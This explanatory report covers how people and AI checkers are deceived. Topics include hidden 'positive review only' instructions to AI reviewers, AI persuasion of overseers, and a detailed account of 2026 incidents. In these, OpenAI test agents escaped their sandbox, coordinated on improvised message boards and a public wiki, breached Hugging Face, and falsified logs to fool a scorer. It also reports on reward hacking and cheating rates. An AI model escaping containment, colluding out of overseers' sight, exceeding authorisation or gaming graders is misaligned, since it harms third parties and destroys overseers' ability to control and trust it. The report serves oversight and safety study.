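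An agency can avoid bothering most participants by contacting only a sample of them. If 400 randomly chosen people all replied, the agency would know the share of false messages to within about 5 percentage points. At Southern California's response rate, it would have to contact nearly 14,000 people to get 400 replies, and those who replied might not be representative. Telephone calls or letters might get more replies. But while a sample can show that a batch is suspect, it can't identify most of the false messages in it. If the agency threw out the whole batch, it would also discard genuine messages, like those from the two people who confirmed theirs.

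California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, states that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to take part in public proceedings. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)). People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban on impersonation would not cover a campaign like CiviClick's even if some of the messages were forged, though other laws against submitting false documents might.

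The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide. According to the committee's analysis, those tools cover images, audio and video, so they may help detect a faked appearance at an online hearing but not a fake email. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, feared that agencies could label a real person as an AI and ignore their request. It also warned that the bill could deter researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies.

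Agencies could require organised campaigns to reveal who paid for them. This would help officials interpret a flood of similar emails even if every sender was real, and Klink's silence about his funders shows why it might be needed. The rule would not burden individual commenters, but small groups would have more paperwork, and some of their donors might stop giving if their names became public. A campaign willing to forge messages might also lie about its funding.

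California's long-standing ban on fake lobbying messages has done little to stop floods of comments. The state has recorded one enforcement action under it, a $2,000 fine in 2012. In July 2026 the state extended the ban from lobbyists to the organisations that employ them, but the underlying law covers lobbying of state bodies, not local ones.

If an agency weighs arguments instead of counting messages, 20,000 emails that make the same point about cost add little to the first one. US law already requires federal agencies to base their rules on reasoned decisions. Some agencies now use AI to sort comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's tool judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal. A flood of comments can still mislead officials if they rely on the resulting totals.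 A tool that grouped comments by argument would be more useful, as long as staff read examples from each group and checked for unusual points the tool had missed.

This approach favours people who can make a technical case, often with the help of lawyers. A tenant who writes only that she can't afford a new heater may have no original argument, but the number of people in her position matters to the decision. An agency could estimate that number by surveying a random sample of residents. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. A campaign could not add responses, because the agency would choose whom to ask. The survey would cost money, and people outside the sample would have less influence than they do when officials count comments.

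## How are the people and AI tools that do the checking deceived?

Even when inspectors have genuine evidence and time to read it, an adversary can try to influence the person or AI tool that judges it. The EU AI Act relies heavily on human judgment. Its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU postponed this requirement, along with other rules, in May 2026.

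Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and bring the system to a safe stop. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence. How far each requirement applies depends on the circumstances.

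Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible responses | A judge sees a "high risk" score for a defendant and then mostly notices evidence that fits it |
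| Causal power | A real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button doesn't work |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that the overseer's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks | A manager responsible for fair hiring must also invite only the top-ranked candidates |

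Article 14 covers the first three conditions much better than the fourth. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act regulates people's actions but barely addresses their motives, although its fines give companies a reason to comply. An overseer who wants a university admissions system to discriminate could have all the knowledge and power that the article requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop such a person, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

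An adversary can try to undermine any of the four conditions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Germany's federal information security office and two research institutions, concludes that human oversight is itself a target for attack.

### Impersonation of officials

Attackers can mislead overseers by posing as someone they trust. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, and the impostors wanted access to their accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that someone had contacted senators, governors and business executives while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. Others became suspicious when the impostor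 asked questions about the president that Wiles should have been able to answer.

In June 2025 someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that The Washington Post described. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

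These cases show that impostors can copy an official's voice and are willing to try it on senior people, but not how often they succeed. None of the cases involved the oversight of AI systems, but overseers are exposed to the same trick because they take instructions from superiors. Calling the superior back on a number the overseer already has would defeat most attempts, however good the imitation.

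Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise impersonation, using role-play and simulated phishing messages (fake messages designed to steal passwords). Overseers should also have a set procedure for reporting threats and a secure channel for whistleblowing. To make bribery harder, organisations should define conflicts of interest clearly and require staff to disclose them.

The technical measures that Ditz and colleagues recommend are mostly standard computer security. They say organisations should encrypt the data that overseers receive, watch their networks for intruders and filter out floods of traffic that could cut overseers off from the AI system. Organisations should also keep records of the system's components and training data, which makes tampering easier to detect. An independent team should regularly attack the whole oversight setup, because the software keeps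 changing. They call this a minimum list. They derived it by applying a standard security method to a generic model of oversight, and did not measure how much each step helps.

### Can AI persuade the people who check it?

Training against impostors may not protect overseers from an AI system that convinces them nothing is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems could sway the people who audit them. They did not test this, but they compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations.

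In three of the experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

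| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

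The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more people, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. These results are worrying for overseers who read long explanations from an AI system. But length and speed changed together in the experiment, so it does not prove that making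 more claims caused the greater persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the experiments on policy, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

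The AI in these experiments argued openly for a position. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

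The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion, which is within the margin of error, and about 21 for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, despite having more than twice as many persuasive conversations. The covert chatbot's arguments were also shorter, typically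 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Some users noticed something was wrong. Those with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions had changed. But they deliberately kept their instructions to the chatbot restrained, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

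Trained overseers might be harder to persuade than these voters and donors. The participants gave opinions on policies that reasonable people disagree about, or decided what to do with a pound, and faced no penalty for being wrong. An overseer can check a system's explanation against its logs, has to justify decisions and is paid to be sceptical. Knowing more about the issue may also help a little. In the British experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more and by 7.0 among those who knew less.

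In other ways, overseers may be easier to influence. Covert persuasion about basic income had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up, but an overseer deals with the AI system's behaviour every day. Although persuasion fades within months, an overseer could approve a dangerous system before it does. Overseers may also depend on the system to explain work that they couldn't do themselves.

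An experiment with real auditors could settle much of this. Researchers could plant faults in an AI system, give half the auditors the system's explanation of its own behaviour and the other half only the logs, and count the faults each group missed. In the meantime, limiting the length of AI explanations would be an easy but incomplete precaution, because the AI that Hackenburg's team held to human length and speed still moved opinions by roughly 10 points.

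### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Deceiving an AI tool can take much less effort than persuading a person, because a language model may follow instructions in the document it is supposed to judge. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive review only'* that it had found such instructions in 17 research manuscripts. The manuscripts came from eight countries and 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. The instructions were for AI tools to review the paper favourably, and human readers would not normally see them.

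The target was peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers give this work to a chatbot, although many conferences forbid it. A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the manuscripts defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. A KAIST researcher called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn.

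The professor is right that reviewers who secretly use AI are also breaking the rules. But a trap for them has to leave a recognisable trace, such as an odd phrase in the review. An instruction to praise the paper leaves no clear trace, and it benefits the author whenever the AI follows it. The defence would be more convincing if the authors had told the organisers about the trap beforehand.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, rejected this defence in 2025. It said that hiding instructions to get a favourable review is misconduct, even though its reviewers were not supposed to use AI. It compared this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong whether or not the reviewer is allowed to accept it.

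For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. To catch reviewers who broke the rules, the organisers used hidden text that would make an AI-written review contain particular phrases. In March 2026 they reported rejecting nearly 500 papers from reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it anyway.

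The 17 manuscripts are only the ones that journalists found, and they do not show that the hidden instructions changed any decision. Still, the same weakness could affect agencies that use AI to sort public comments, since anyone can submit one. Agencies could reduce the risk by giving the AI only what a human reader would see.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Checkers also miss problems when nobody is trying to deceive them. To show that an attack took place, investigators need evidence of something aimed at the checker, such as a forged voice message or hidden text. If they find only a missed fault, the cause may be how the organisation designed the checker's job.

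Suppose an AI system makes a mistake once in 500 cases and an overseer reviews 50 cases a day. She will see a mistake about once every ten working days, and she would be right 99.8% of the time if she accepted everything. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems like this, because it makes sense for people to turn their attention to other work. People also learn to be careless when nothing goes wrong for a while.

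Employers can make this worse. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets may reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly, and that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. When something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame for a failure that the designers or the organisation caused.

Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since knowing about the bias does not make the job less dull. Changing the order of work may help more. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think through a case themselves before deciding partly reduced the influence of the AI's answer, although people liked the system less. An organisation could also have overseers record their own judgment before seeing the system's.

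AI checkers have biases too. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model grades its own work, the developer could therefore get inflated scores without anyone intending it. Developers also use AI to monitor their own agents, and outside tests have found gaps in that monitoring.

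Using several agents does not necessarily solve the problem, because each may leave the checking to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

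With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least affected. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

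On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to try to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The evidence was weaker for the news task. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour also knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased it, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

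Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers would need to check whether the remedy works for their own models.

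## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". OpenAI's agents had also been using other organisations' systems without permission since May, but the public learned of much of this only in September, after outside researchers went looking for it.

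The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. It relied on the test environment to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

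### Messages and outside websites, May to June

The first known messages between agents appeared during training on fairly ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May some agents, helped by information from the board, had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

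About two weeks after the first note, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August mentions no action in response. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July about the message board or how much the communication mattered.

By then agents had also used at least two outside services. On 11 May they uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI and published their findings four months later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve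 public information".

Even if the tasks were harmless, an agent carrying them out can still abuse someone else's service. OpenAI's technical report was published 16 days before the researchers' findings. It dated the earliest confirmed file that OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside platform to 26 May, more than two weeks after the RubyGems uploads. OpenAI's investigators had either missed the uploads or treated them as outside the report's scope.

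The other service was DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 names posted some 18,000 messages there over about six weeks. Other outlets give totals of 15,000 to 17,000 messages. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions.

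According to a timeline on Willison's blog, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, three weeks after they began, and the activity stopped on 22 June. TechSpot reports that the moderator started deleting pages and that one agent made a backup page it expected to survive longer.

### The outage of 4 July

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a security monitor flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

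The agents continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the store unavailable. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a replacement store, which also erased the message board. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the store's developer, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

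These measures fixed the software but did not address the agents' behaviour. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI later invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

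On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents used the credentials and several unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Over the following two days they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI does not name. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

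Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It suspected that an AI agent had acted on its own but did not know whose agent it was, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the intrusion, so both companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research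 model.

### How long each episode took to become public

OpenAI left the earlier incidents out of its July announcement. It did not describe the messages from May or the attack on its package store until a security conference on 5 August, as Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The delays below run from the first known action in each case.

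| What the agents did | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other, from 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | 5 August (85 days) |
| Uploaded packages to RubyGems, 11 May | Outside researchers traced them to OpenAI | 11 September (123 days) |
| Posted on the German wiki, from 11 May | A moderator, on 2 June | 4 September (116 days) |
| Took control of the package store, 26 June | OpenAI, from an alert on 27 June and the outage | 5 August (40 days) |
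| Entered Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Broke further into OpenAI's systems, from 13 July | OpenAI, from an alert on 19 July | 5 August (23 days) |

The delay over the wiki seems to have come from a decision about disclosure as well as from poor detection. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. OpenAI then told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that report. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the wiki an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already published. This implies that OpenAI knew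 about the wiki before the researchers came forward, but doesn't show how long before.

OpenAI has a point that a report on one intrusion need not list every other case of bad behaviour. But its report also covered unauthorised communication in May, including activity on Hugging Face that OpenAI considered unrelated to the July attack, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that the account of May was more complete than it was. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Whether the law already required a report is a separate question.

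After the wiki findings appeared, volunteers began finding traces of agents on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These agents appear to be OpenAI's, but that is less certain than in the RubyGems case, where the company confirmed the agents were its own.

### Where the accounts differ

Some accounts give different dates. Fortune reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of production systems to 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's own record starts on 9 July, with activity on an outside system, and shows the agents reaching production on 11 July. So the two dates probably refer to different stages of the same attack.

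The disagreement about motive matters more. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already thought their tasks were impossible, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained the flags.

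They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, but hundreds of them attacked another company, partly to get past a safeguard that did not exist. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, largely agrees with Wijk and colleagues on this point. The remedy depends on the motive, because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents that want answers but do little to stop agents that want to deceive the scorer.

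The accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%, contained altered entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if OpenAI has an unaltered copy of the records, or if it means that the steps the agents took to set up the deception were still visible.

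All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators. Still, the agents falsified evidence in records that an investigator would rely on, and more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and training that had rewarded similar behaviour. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and some of these attempts earned rewards.

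Agents also influenced each other. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if this were permission. Of 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused and called the attack unethical, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

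These explanations are based on what the agents wrote and on patterns in training, and they fit the timing well. But OpenAI did not train a second model without the suspected causes to see whether the behaviour disappeared, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

Models from developers other than OpenAI had also left their test environments. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own models' activity and found that several had previously reached the internet and hacked into companies from environments that were supposed to be sealed. Meta later found that its models had done the same, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed another case of one of its models hacking an outside system during testing,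 the fourth by Reuters' count.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, also found that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The problem therefore extended beyond OpenAI's test environment and beyond companies testing their own models. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have featured in incidents involving other companies' agents.

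Anthropic found the breaches only when another company's incident prompted a search. Organisations that search old records will find more incidents than those that don't, so a company that has disclosed four incidents may have safer models than one that has disclosed none.

### How the checks failed

OpenAI had tested its environment, and the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get out of it. But OpenAI had removed the safeguards that might have limited the damage if containment failed. It used monitors that read models' reasoning for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. Many agents also shared credentials for the package store, which let them use it to communicate without hacking anything. Each of these choices made the tests easier to run or more informative, but together they left little to stop agents chosen for their hacking ability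 once they got out.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their actions quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the monitors after the incident to recognise this type of behaviour, so the result does not show how well they would detect a new type.

A better monitor would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff did not act adequately on the warnings they had. A team saw the unauthorised communication in May. Responders saw it again on 27 June and let the test continue. After the outage, OpenAI restarted testing within two days of confirming that agents had taken administrator control of one of its systems. If it had first read a sample of the agents' reasoning, it would probably have learned that they were cooperating and trying to get out. OpenAI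 has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Outsiders found some of what OpenAI had missed or not disclosed, partly by luck. Hugging Face had its own security team and a strong reason to investigate. The wiki kept a history of its edits, so researchers could rebuild deleted pages. If the agents had used a private server or a service that deletes its logs, they would have left much less for outsiders to find.

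The independent investigation was also limited by its terms. OpenAI set its scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the wiki, the RubyGems uploads, the first messages in May and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this pressure affected some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

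The investigators had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to use AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the conduct of the agents under investigation too charitably. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent had acted deceptively when it tried to insert malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

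### How common is this behaviour?

These incidents provide little evidence about how often agents try to leave their test environments. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and that it redacted some quantitative details. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of 20,000 agents, but only 1.5% of 80,000.

Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because the agents did not act independently. One agent set up the main board, and many others found it and joined. If that first agent had stopped early, the percentage might have been far lower. Calculating a rate for Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute would require the number of test runs they searched as well as the number of incidents they found.

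The July tests were also unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, given many of them tasks with no known solution, and removed safeguards that its customers' agents have. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it is a good reason not to apply the July figures to ordinary users' agents.

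The incidents in May are harder to attribute to hacking tests. The agents that left the first notes were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein database, and OpenAI says those on RubyGems were also doing benign tasks. These agents did far less damage than the ones in July, but they show that an agent can break out of its environment without a hacking assignment, and that a missing file can be enough to prompt it.

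## Should AI systems be treated as adversaries?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop them. Observers disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some see software that pursues the score it was trained on in any way the test doesn't prevent. Others think overseers should assume the worst because some models reason about being tested or trained. A third group sees such incidents as accidents of complex organisations, and thinks calling the software an adversary distracts from the people who ran it.

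An overseer who treats a model as an adversary assumes that it will find any weakness in the oversight that it is capable of finding, and doesn't rely on its account of what it did. This takes substantial resources, so it is important to know when the assumption is justified.

### Pursuing the score

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a trick gets a high score, training reinforces it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose designer wants a clean house but rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot may learn to hide things under tables, without any wish to deceive its owner.

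Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising AI behavior from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, so these surprises generally came up while researchers were studying something else. Dharna and colleagues attribute them to the same process that produces real discoveries, such as the unconventional move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Because they chose cases for being surprising, the collection can't show how common reward hacking is.

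Evaluators have begun to measure cheating by AI models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

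METR did not publish a percentage, but it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
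| Counted as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

The normal rule can underrate a model, because the model might have solved some of the tasks even if it had not cheated. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

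The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a matching count of 67 out of 475 runs, and puts Claude Mythos Preview at 37 runs, or about 8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

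*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger comparison from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions, for 1,518 runs in all. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, leaving 26.1% of the tasks solved honestly. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

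How closely people look can explain part of such a difference. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first searched for reward hacking by checking runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run on three groups of tasks and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

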